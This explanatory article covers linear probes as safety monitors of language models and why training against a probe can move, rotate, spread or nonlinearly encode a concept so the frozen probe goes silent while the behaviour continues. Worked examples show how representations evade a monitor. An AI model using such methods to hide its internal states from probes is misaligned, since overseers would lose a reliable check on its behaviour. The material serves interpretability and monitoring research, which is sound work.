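# Why neural networks can easily hide concepts from probes

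## What a probe measures and what it means to hide a concept from it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information, such as the grammatical role of a word or the toxicity of a reply. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed linear probes for studying a network's intermediate layers. Probes have since become a safety tool as well. They can detect properties that a model does not report, and they need only a few hundred labelled examples (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). But further training can change the network so that an existing probe's score drops even though the network still uses the concept.

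### Activation vectors, the residual stream and gradient descent

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them with its weights (numbers learned during training), and produces a new list. The list a layer produces for one token (a word or part of a word) or for a whole input is called an activation vector, written h below.

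Current language models are mostly transformers, and in a transformer the layers share one running activation vector per token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it:

h (after the layer) = h (before it) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each token separately. The stream at any layer equals the input's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). In the four models that Tsatsos studied, the vector has between 3,584 and 5,120 entries.

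Gradient descent sets the network's weights. A loss function measures how badly the network did on a batch of examples. The gradient shows how steeply the loss would rise or fall if a given weight increased slightly, and training then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This is repeated many thousands of times. An ordinary loss depends only on the network's outputs, so any internal encoding that produces the same outputs gets the same loss.

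### From an activation vector to a probe's score

A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as a probability. Take a toy case with two entries, w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The activation vector (2, 1) gives z = 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and p of about 0.88. The vector (7, 11) gives 14 − 11 − 1 = 2, the same score exactly, because the step from one to the other runs at a right angle to w. With two entries there is one such direction. With 4,096 there are 4,095 independent ones, and together they make up the null space of the probe: all the directions in which activations can change without changing the score.

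A useful running example is the toxicity probe that Wehner and Fritz (2025) describe in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They gave Gemma-3-1B, a small open model without alignment training, toxic comments from an online discussion dataset and had it write replies of up to 64 tokens. At each layer, they averaged the activation vectors over the generated tokens of each reply. A RoBERTa-based text classifier scored each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1, and replies scoring 0.5 or more were labelled toxic. They then trained the probe with logistic regression on 500 labelled replies, choosing the w and b that make the labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. The probe separated toxic from non-toxic replies best at layer 20, and they used another 50 replies to set the threshold for calling a reply toxic. Because the labels come from the text classifier, the probe learns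 to predict that classifier's labels, which are close to toxicity but not identical to it.

The usual measure of such a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ten replies of each kind there are a hundred pairs, and if the toxic reply has the higher score in 93 of them, the AUROC is 0.93. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if training lowers every score by the same amount. A probe with a fixed threshold may then stop flagging anything, but this is easy to fix. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of safety-trained models after harmful fine-tuning, does so by resetting the threshold on benign prompts while keeping the probe's weights the same. A fall in AUROC is more serious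 because moving the threshold can't reverse it.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, called concept directions, which would explain why a single direction w can capture something as loose as toxicity. Adding a multiple of a concept direction strengthens the concept, and the projection of h onto that direction measures how much of the concept is present. In the strong form, every activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions; in the weak form, only some concepts are encoded as directions. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form and many counterexamples to the strong one, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. This difference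 matters in practice because if training rotates a concept direction, a newly fitted probe will work as well as before, while an old one may not.

A probe's w can also differ from the concept direction, since many different w's can sort the same replies. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes on different samples of the same kind of data, and their weight vectors had low cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in quite different directions.

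### Three ways to train a model further

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict example texts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each next token, so training raises the probability of the examples. Wehner and Fritz trained on toxic comments and added the toxicity probe's output p to the loss as a penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), and samples no new text during training. Its loss for a pair is

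−log sigmoid( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the original model, and β a constant. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. In the toxicity experiment the original model wrote five candidate replies per prompt; the one with the lowest probe score became the preferred reply and the one with the highest became the rejected one.

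In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the current model writes replies, each reply gets a reward, and training makes each reply more or less likely according to its reward. The reward can come from a person, another model or a probe. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from something a program can check. For example, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gave a model 3 points for code that passed its unit tests and half a point for code that only compiled.

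Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution P is from the original model's distribution Q. It is the sum of P(y)·log(P(y)/Q(y)) over all possible outputs y, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. The penalty constrains what the model writes but does not apply directly to its activations.

### Five reasons for a silent probe

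Suppose the toxicity probe flagged many replies before a round of training but flags almost none afterwards, and changing the threshold doesn't help. An investigator can use three kinds of probe to study what changed. A frozen probe is used in training but stays fixed while the network changes. A retrained probe is fitted again to the changed network. A held-out probe is also fitted before training but isn't used in it. If the probe used in training fails but the held-out probes still work, the change was specific to that probe's w. If they all fail, the encoding has probably changed more broadly.

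| What happened | Check that identifies it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour stopped | Behavioural test, plus the old probe on toxic text from another source | Few toxic replies; the old probe still detects the supplied text |
| The network lost the concept | Retrained linear and nonlinear probes at every layer | All close to 0.5 |
| The concept moved | Retrained linear probe | High AUROC where the old probe fails |
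| The concept became readable only nonlinearly | Nonlinear probe, with a control for memorization | Success where a retrained linear probe fails |
| The probe never tracked the concept | Intervention along w in the original network, plus texts that separate toxicity from its usual cues | Little effect on toxicity; errors on the separating texts |

The behavioural test is the easiest to run. Wehner and Fritz had the model answer 100 toxic prompts that it had not met in training and counted the replies that the text classifier called toxic. A low count is evidence of better behaviour, but it doesn't measure what changed inside the model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to cut the average toxicity score of GPT-2 medium, an older language model, from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to elicit toxic replies. Weight vectors that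 promote toxic words remained almost unchanged, but the network had become less likely to activate them. A model may well need to recognise abuse in order to answer it politely. Once a model stops writing toxic replies, its output also provides few positive examples for scoring a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) avoids this problem by refitting probes on a fixed set of labelled completions rather than on the model's new output.

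That work also includes a clear case of a concept moving. The researchers took two models that comply with harmful requests and trained them to lower the score of a frozen harmfulness probe. The probe's part of the loss went to zero, but a separate grader still rated the answers' harmfulness above 0.40 on average, and probes fitted from scratch could still detect harmfulness. Retraining should cover every layer, because a concept can also move to a layer the old probe did not read. Movement alone does not always make a probe fail. Tsatsos measured the direction from safe to unsafe prompts in four models and in versions of them made by ordinary fine-tuning. The direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees after fine-tuning, but the old probes' AUROC changed by less than 0.03 on the main test set.

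If a retrained linear probe also fails, the next step is a nonlinear probe, typically one with a small hidden layer. A positive result needs careful interpretation, because a flexible probe can memorize its training examples or compute the answer itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, describes a control in which the same probe also learns randomly assigned labels. The gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is its selectivity, and linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that one class of probes, trained on a certain amount of data, failed to detect the concept. The claim that the network lost the concept is therefore always relative to the probes that someone has tried, and it is the hardest of the five to establish.

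The remaining possibility is that the probe never tracked the concept, which is best checked before training begins. Toxic text has distinctive vocabulary, so a probe can score well by reacting to the words. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42 percent of a set of alarming-sounding but benign prompts. On another set, where the alarming words occur in both classes, the same probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that had only the text, so they were also picking up something beyond vocabulary. Labels can mislead too. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, fitted probes to the "True" or "False" answer that they had instructed a model to give. In an honest model this answer nearly always matches the facts, so high accuracy there cannot show whether a probe has found the truth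 of a statement or just the model's next word. Showing which it has found requires data where the two differ.

An intervention tests the link by changing the activations and observing the output. Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of their toxicity probe's weight vector from the last layer of GPT-2 medium, and the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245 with a modest loss of fluency. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports a consistent reduction from the same kind of subtraction in four models. These directions are evidently related to toxic output. A null result would be less informative, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues attach this caveat to all such tests.

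Only two of the five outcomes can count as obfuscation: the concept moved, or it became readable only nonlinearly. Both count only if the network still uses the concept. If a retrained probe can find a toxicity signal that no longer affects any output, that signal is a leftover. Distinguishing a leftover from a hidden concept again requires an intervention, this time along the direction the retrained probe found.

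A model doesn't need to intend to hide a concept. "Hiding" is shorthand for a result of gradient descent, which makes small changes to the weights that lower the loss. When a probe's score is part of that loss, a change that lowers the score also lowers the loss, even if it doesn't affect toxicity. Directions shift even when training doesn't involve a probe. In Tsatsos's distilled models, which were fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning, directions for innocuous labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated about as much as the direction for safety.

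## How many ways a network can store the same concept

Fine-tuning can rotate a concept direction by 30 degrees with little effect on the model's performance, because activation space has far more room than any one concept needs. Linear algebra and a few small constructions show how much room there is, without any training experiments. The examples below use a residual stream with 4,096 entries, a common size.

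### One direction out of 4,096

A single probe's null space takes up 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions. Each added probe removes at most one dimension from the null space they share, so ten probes still leave at least 4,086.

A concept doesn't even have to move exactly into the null space, because almost every direction lies close to it. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, which is an angle of roughly 89 degrees. If the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's 4,096 entries sum to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/4,096. The typical size of the cosine is the square root of that, 1/64.

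A frozen probe loses almost all of its signal when training moves a concept to a random direction. Suppose the probe's scores for toxic and harmless replies form two bell curves of equal width, with centres four standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. If the toxicity signal moves to a random direction at the same strength, and the noise along the probe's direction w stays the same, the centres end up 4/64 of a standard deviation apart and the AUROC drops to 0.52. A smaller rotation reduces the signal much less. At 35 degrees, the largest rotation that Tsatsos measured after ordinary fine-tuning, the probe keeps 82 percent of the distance between the centres and an AUROC of 0.99. This is consistent with the small losses of the old probes in that study.

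Real activations don't spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, and we have no reason to assume that training would pick a direction at random. Later layers, like the probe, also respond to particular directions, so if the toxicity signal moves to a new direction, the network can't use it unless the weights of those layers change too.

### Rotating the whole network

They can change with it at no cost to the output. Take a trained transformer and multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by a rotation matrix R: the token embeddings, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. Then apply the reverse rotation R⁻¹ inside every matrix that reads from the stream, including the last one, which produces the next-token probabilities. Since R(a + b) = Ra + Rb, the stream now holds Rh wherever it used to hold h. A reading matrix A becomes AR⁻¹, and it computes

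(A R⁻¹)(R h) = A h

which is what it computed before. Apart from rounding, the rotated network gives the same output as the original on every input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make this argument for word embeddings, using any invertible matrix M and its inverse. They count the residual stream, too, among the representations without a privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes its axes more special than any other set of directions.

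The frozen probe has no such correction. The toy probe from the previous section had w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For the activation vector (2, 1), it gave z = 2, a probability of 0.88. A quarter turn sends (2, 1) to (−1, 2), and the old probe now gives z = −2 − 2 − 1 = −5, a probability of 0.007. Rotating w by the same quarter turn gives (1, 2), and a probe with these weights and the same bias gives z = 2 again. So a retrained linear probe works exactly as well on the rotated network as the old probe did on the original.

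Rotations of a 4,096-dimensional space have 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 free parameters, about 8.4 million. Many rotations change very little. For example, a rotation in the plane that contains the toxicity direction and one other direction leaves the remaining 4,094 dimensions unchanged. A quarter turn in that plane swaps toxicity with whatever lay along the other direction, and only the weights that read or write those two directions need to change to compensate.

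Normalization layers complicate the argument slightly, because transformers rescale the stream before each read. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides h by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by its own learned gain. A rotation preserves the length of h, so it doesn't affect the division, but it mixes entries that can have different gains. We can fix this by multiplying the gains into the reading matrix that follows and setting them to 1. The older layer normalization also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out the direction where all entries are equal. R must therefore leave that direction in place, unless we first build the subtraction into the writing matrices. With these adjustments, the argument is exact for rotations. Unlike the argument for plain word embeddings, it does not hold for every invertible matrix, because a matrix that stretches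 h changes the number that normalization divides by.

The hidden layer of an MLP can't be rotated freely like the stream, because its activation function acts on each entry separately. For example, the activation function ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The entries of this layer, called neurons, can be reordered but not mixed.

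### More features than dimensions

A single concept would still have few places to go if every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, since 4,096 dimensions hold only 4,096 of those. Superposition relaxes that requirement. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input x is a list of five features, a matrix W compresses it to two numbers, and the output is

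ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The features differ in importance, meaning how heavily the loss weights errors on each one. When all five features are always active, the trained network gives each of the two most important ones its own dimension and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80 percent of the time, the network keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it keeps all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

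The pentagon shows how a network can tolerate overlap. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1 and one feature has the value 1 while the rest are 0, then WᵀWx is 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two on the far side. ReLU sets the negative values to zero. A bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' values as well, though it lowers the active feature's value to 0.69, which longer directions can make up for. This method fails when several features are active together, because their interference adds up. If each feature is zero 90 percent of the time, two or more of the five are active on only 8 percent of inputs.

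*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the breakdown with colours. If a network stores red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point, and no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two of the three colours can be present at once, each point corresponds to only one set of values.

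In high dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller than in a pentagon. Under the Welch bound, the largest overlap among n directions in m dimensions is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For a million features in 4,096 dimensions this minimum is 0.0156, about the same as the typical overlap between two random directions, 1/64. The number of features that can be active at the same time is more tightly limited. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for well-spread directions, a ReLU-type decoder can recover any combination of active features if their number is at most on the order of √m, which is 64 for 4,096 dimensions. If features switch on at random, the number can be on the order of m/log n, several times larger.

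A network must also compute the features it stores, and that takes more width than storing them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes a result by Adler and Shavit for families of simple logical functions. A layer of width m can represent exponentially many such features, but a network of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that can compute any function in the family has at most about m²/log m outputs. So a shortage of directions is unlikely to stop a concept from moving. The weights needed to compute the concept and write it elsewhere are scarcer than the directions.

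Whether a linear probe can read a feature in superposition depends on more than its overlap with other features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of superposition. It defines features as being in superposition if each one's direction overlaps with another's and a single decoder can recover all of them with an R² of at least 1 − ε. Here R² is the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains, and ε is a chosen tolerance. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can reach that R², and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can.

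Linear superposition arises when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on chunks of Wikipedia text, using the presence or absence of 10,000 common words as the features. Some of the interference between features was useful. When "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" helps reconstruct "Christmas", because the two words often occur together. The words for months formed a circle, and related words formed clusters. The clusters were distinct when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker when it had 800, but they returned at 800 when training penalized large weights. If toxicity overlaps in the same way with insults, threats and anger, a linear decoder could partly reconstruct it from those features even when its own direction is no longer active, so correlation would make the concept harder to hide from a retrained probe.

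Shi and colleagues give an example of nonlinear superposition with two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only h = f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear decoder that estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) is wrong only when both features are present. At p = 0.05 its R² is 0.95, while the best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 at every p.

A linear probe for f₁ does well here when measured by AUROC. The value of h is 1 when f₁ is present alone, 0 when neither or both are present, and −1 when f₂ is present alone. At p = 0.05, ranking inputs by h gives f₁ an AUROC of 0.976. The linear decoder loses so much R² because it assigns different numbers to inputs with neither feature and inputs with only f₂, even though f₁ is absent from both. That difference barely affects the ranking. So a feature can be in nonlinear superposition and still be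 easy for an ordinary probe to detect.

### A code that no linear probe can read

Hiding a concept from every linear probe requires a different construction. Suppose a network stores two signs, s₁ and s₂, each −1 or 1, along two directions of its residual stream. The concept c is 1 when the signs differ and 0 when they agree. All four combinations of signs are equally common.

| s₁ | s₂ | c | ReLU(s₁ − s₂) | ReLU(s₂ − s₁) | Half the sum |
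|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average activation vector is (0, 0) both when c is 1 and when c is 0, so logistic regression learns zero weights and gives every input a probability of 0.5. Choosing w by hand doesn't help. The two inputs with c = 1 get the scores b ± (w₁ − w₂), and the two with c = 0 get b ± (w₁ + w₂). Because both pairs are symmetric around b, the input with the concept scores higher than the one without it in two of the four possible comparisons, counting each tie as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 for every w.

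"Chance" has to refer to AUROC here rather than accuracy, because a probe with w = (1, −1), b = 0 and a threshold of 1 on the raw score classifies three of the four combinations correctly. Its 75 percent accuracy would make it look informative.

The network can easily recover c from this code. Two neurons in one MLP layer are enough to compute (ReLU(s₁ − s₂) + ReLU(s₂ − s₁))/2, which equals c in every row, as the last column shows. A network could hide toxicity this way by using s₁ for an unrelated property, such as whether the prompt is a question, and setting s₂ to −s₁ when the reply is toxic and to s₁ otherwise.

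But this code fully hides the concept from linear probes only if s₁ is balanced among both the toxic and the harmless replies. If s₁ is 1 in 60 percent of each group, a linear probe that reads −s₂ has an AUROC of 0.60. The network also has to compute the flipped sign in one layer and undo it in another. A feature stored along a direction needs neither step, and Elhage and colleagues expect nonlinear representations to be inefficient in general for this reason. If the MLP writes c back to the residual stream as a single number, a linear probe one layer later can read it, so the concept is hidden only at the layers between its encoding and its first use.

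Some evidence suggests that language models respond nonlinearly to directions in their activations. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, a vector added to the activations to change a model's behaviour, that steered the model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steered toward different tasks, and whose sum steered toward a third, unrelated task. If a concept corresponded to a middle range of w·h, with other things on either side, no threshold on w·h would separate it well. However, Hewitt found these vectors by searching for them, so they show what a network can be made to do with an unusual activation, which is weaker evidence about how it stores its own concepts.

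### Copies, noise and capacity

A network can also store a concept more than once. Suppose it stores toxicity along four perpendicular directions, each with independent noise. Averaging the four readings halves the noise, and if one copy disappears, three remain.

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) works out the trade-off for dropout, a training technique that sets a random fraction D of the neurons in a layer to zero. Without redundancy, every dropout layer destroys a fraction D of the information that reaches it, so an original capacity C shrinks to about C(1 − D)^N after N layers. If the network spreads each item over several neurons, later layers can restore what is missing, and the network can carry about C(1 − D) through all N layers. With D = 0.1 and N = 20, about 12 percent of the capacity remains without redundancy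 and 90 percent remains with it.

A redundant code can't use the full capacity C, even when there is no noise. In the simplest case, storing four copies of every feature in 4,096 dimensions leaves room for 1,024 features instead of 4,096. Networks seem to lie somewhere between the extremes. Marshall and Kirchner measured how quickly the variance of the activations falls from the strongest direction to the weaker ones, and took a steep fall as a sign of redundancy. In an image network trained without dropout, the early and late layers were more redundant than the middle ones, and more dropout generally made the fall steeper. In a language model, the fall was slow at every depth, which by this measure means relatively little redundancy.

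A network can evade a frozen probe especially easily if it stores several copies of a concept. Four copies that always agree add up to one longer direction, and a probe can separate the classes with almost any mixture of them. This may partly explain why Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes had such different weights, although a few hundred labelled examples would allow many different weights even without copies. If training removes only the mixture that the frozen probe measures, the network can rely more on the remaining copies without learning a new way to represent toxicity.

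A code can be distributed across neurons without being redundant. Shi and colleagues take two features, each stored on its own neuron, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but neither feature has a second copy. The feature directions are still at right angles, and a retrained linear probe can decode them as well as before.

### If most neurons have a single job

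Much of the interest in superposition came from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. If a network has more concepts than neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one. In October 2026, Cammarata challenged this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the standard evidence, including a case in the image model InceptionV1 that Cammarata had helped to find. In that case, a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could extract it again, but according to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the model's last layer easy to interpret.

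The essay makes a similar case for language models. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two poles, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

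Work from other groups supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, the separate networks that researchers train to untangle superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the token "John".

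*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter model raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. It also reports that some neurons are polysemantic. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs per token falls from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent as size increases, but the number of neurons grows about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a large model's prediction depends on a great many of them at once.

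Even if Cammarata is right, the null-space and rotation arguments still hold, because they concern the residual stream and don't depend on any assumption about neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so the layers share one set of coordinates. Rotating the whole network rotates these shared coordinates together and leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

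Superposition is more plausible in the residual stream than in the MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but none in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The number of neurons supports the claim about the stream. As *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains, each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, which gives 458,752 such vectors in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. They can't all be at right angles, even if the neurons themselves have no superposition. The more the neurons' roles differ, the more different things the stream has to hold.

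The same research gives some support to the idea that networks store concepts redundantly, or at least in a distributed way. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. However, Linsefors doubts that correcting for interference with an error-correcting code would benefit a network, so the deliberate-looking redundancy that Marshall and Kirchner describe may be rare in language models.

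Rotating the neurons of an MLP changes what the network computes, so a neuron with one clear function is a more stable place to look for a concept than a direction in the residual stream. To escape a monitor that reads such neurons, training would have to change what they respond to or move their function to other neurons. For now, this stability comes with lower accuracy. Neurons that Shone and Dunlap picked by their triggers and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

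### Room that training may not use

These arguments show that a network has room to store a concept elsewhere, but not that training will put it there. The rotation argument suggests why it might not. Every rotated version of a network has the same ordinary loss, so the loss is flat along the rotations and doesn't push gradient descent toward any of them. The two-sign code works on paper because someone chose its weights, not because training found them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

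A probe can also find a function that the network doesn't use, which Shi and colleagues call the existence-versus-use gap. They cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable MLPs with random weights make the logical AND of every pair of input features readable to a linear map, so a probe can find a function that the network never learned.

The choice of loss can determine whether a network learns to represent more features than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest, although a code in which features shared neurons was possible. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, training found a shared code in which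 each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

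## What training does when a probe's score enters the loss or the reward

Ordinary training doesn't favor moving a concept away from a probe, but a penalty on the probe's score does. The two main ways to apply this penalty are to add the score to the loss and differentiate through the probe, or to subtract the score from the reward in reinforcement learning. The two objectives have nearly the same formula, but they change the weights differently.

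### The gradient of a penalty on the score

Take supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of texts, with a penalty λp added to the loss. Here p = sigmoid(w·h + b) is the score of a frozen probe, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), and the derivative of w·h + b with respect to h is w, so the chain rule gives

gradient of λp with respect to h = λ · p(1 − p) · w

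This gradient always lies along w, whatever the input, so the penalty exerts no force at all within the probe's null space.

The gradient's size depends on p through the factor p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. For the toy probe with w = (2, −1), the activation vector (2, 1) has p = 0.88 and a factor of 0.105, so with λ = 1 the gradient is (0.21, −0.105). After the quarter turn that lowered p to 0.007, the factor is also about 0.007, so the penalty's gradient is close to zero even though the network has lost no information.

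Other penalties give different gradients. With −log(1 − p), the usual loss for teaching a classifier the label "harmless", the gradient is λpw, which stays strong when the probe is confident and fades only as its score falls. Penalizing the raw score w·h + b gives a constant gradient, λw, which keeps pushing the score down however low it gets. All three gradients lie along w.

The penalty depends on the weights only through h, so its gradient reaches every weight that helps compute h but none in the layers after the probe. The text-prediction loss still trains those later layers, so they can adapt to whatever the penalty does to h.

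In supervised fine-tuning the texts are given, so the model can't lower the probe's score by writing milder text. If the texts are toxic and a representation of toxicity helps to predict them, the only way to lower the penalty without predicting worse is to change the activations on those texts. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a developer who punishes a network for using a concept such as race or dishonesty while still rewarding it for completing its tasks. The network can avoid the punishment by rotating or dispersing its representation of the concept.

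### A worked example with two numbers

The smallest case of this has two activations, a₁ and a₂. On toxic text the task needs their sum to be 1.2, and on harmless text both are 0. The probe reads a₁, and the penalty is its square. On toxic text the loss is

L = (a₁ + a₂ − 1.2)² + a₁²

The gradient for a₁ is 2(a₁ + a₂ − 1.2) + 2a₁, and for a₂ it is 2(a₁ + a₂ − 1.2). Training starts at (1.0, 0.2), where the task is solved exactly and most of the signal is in a₁. The task error is zero there, so the gradient comes only from the penalty and equals (2, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the first update moves the point to (0.8, 0.2).

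Now the sum is 1.0, which is 0.2 too low. The task contributes −0.4 to each gradient, and the penalty adds 1.6 to the gradient for a₁. The total is (1.2, −0.4), and the next step gives (0.68, 0.24). Later steps keep lowering a₁ and raising a₂.

| Step | a₁ (what the probe reads) | a₂ | Sum (what the task needs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
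| 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.18 | 1.19 |

The values approach (0, 1.2), where both parts of the loss are zero. The probe now reads 0 on both toxic and harmless text, the task is intact, and a new linear probe that reads a₂ separates the two kinds of text perfectly. The penalty acted only on a₁. Shrinking a₁ raised the task loss, and the task's gradient lowered it again by changing a₂.

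The repair was easy because the output already depended on a₂. If the later layers are fixed and use only a₁, the loss is (a₁ − 1.2)² + a₁², and training converges to a₁ = 0.6. At that value, the model does worse on the task and the probe still detects the concept.

Suppose the later layers can change, and let the output be v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ with trainable weights v₁ and v₂. The gradient for a₂ is then proportional to v₂, and the gradient for v₂ is proportional to a₂. The new route through a₂ can therefore grow unless both are exactly zero. Exact zeros are unlikely in a stream that holds many overlapping features.

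If the later weights are trainable, the network can also leave the concept where it is and shrink its signal. With v₁ = 12 and a₁ = 0.1, the output is still 1.2, but the penalty falls from 1.44 to 0.01. The smaller signal would evade detection at a fixed threshold, but it would lower the AUROC only if noise along the probe's direction doesn't shrink with it.

### What repeated refitting adds

Suppose the developer notices that the probe no longer detects the concept and fits a new one, which reads a₂. If the new probe replaces the old one in the loss, the penalty becomes a₂² and the code moves back to (1.2, 0), where the old probe would have detected it. If both probes stay in the loss, training settles at (0.4, 0.4), with a sum of only 0.8. But if the output also read a third number that had no penalty, training would move the whole signal there. Each new probe that stays in the loss therefore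 penalizes one more direction.

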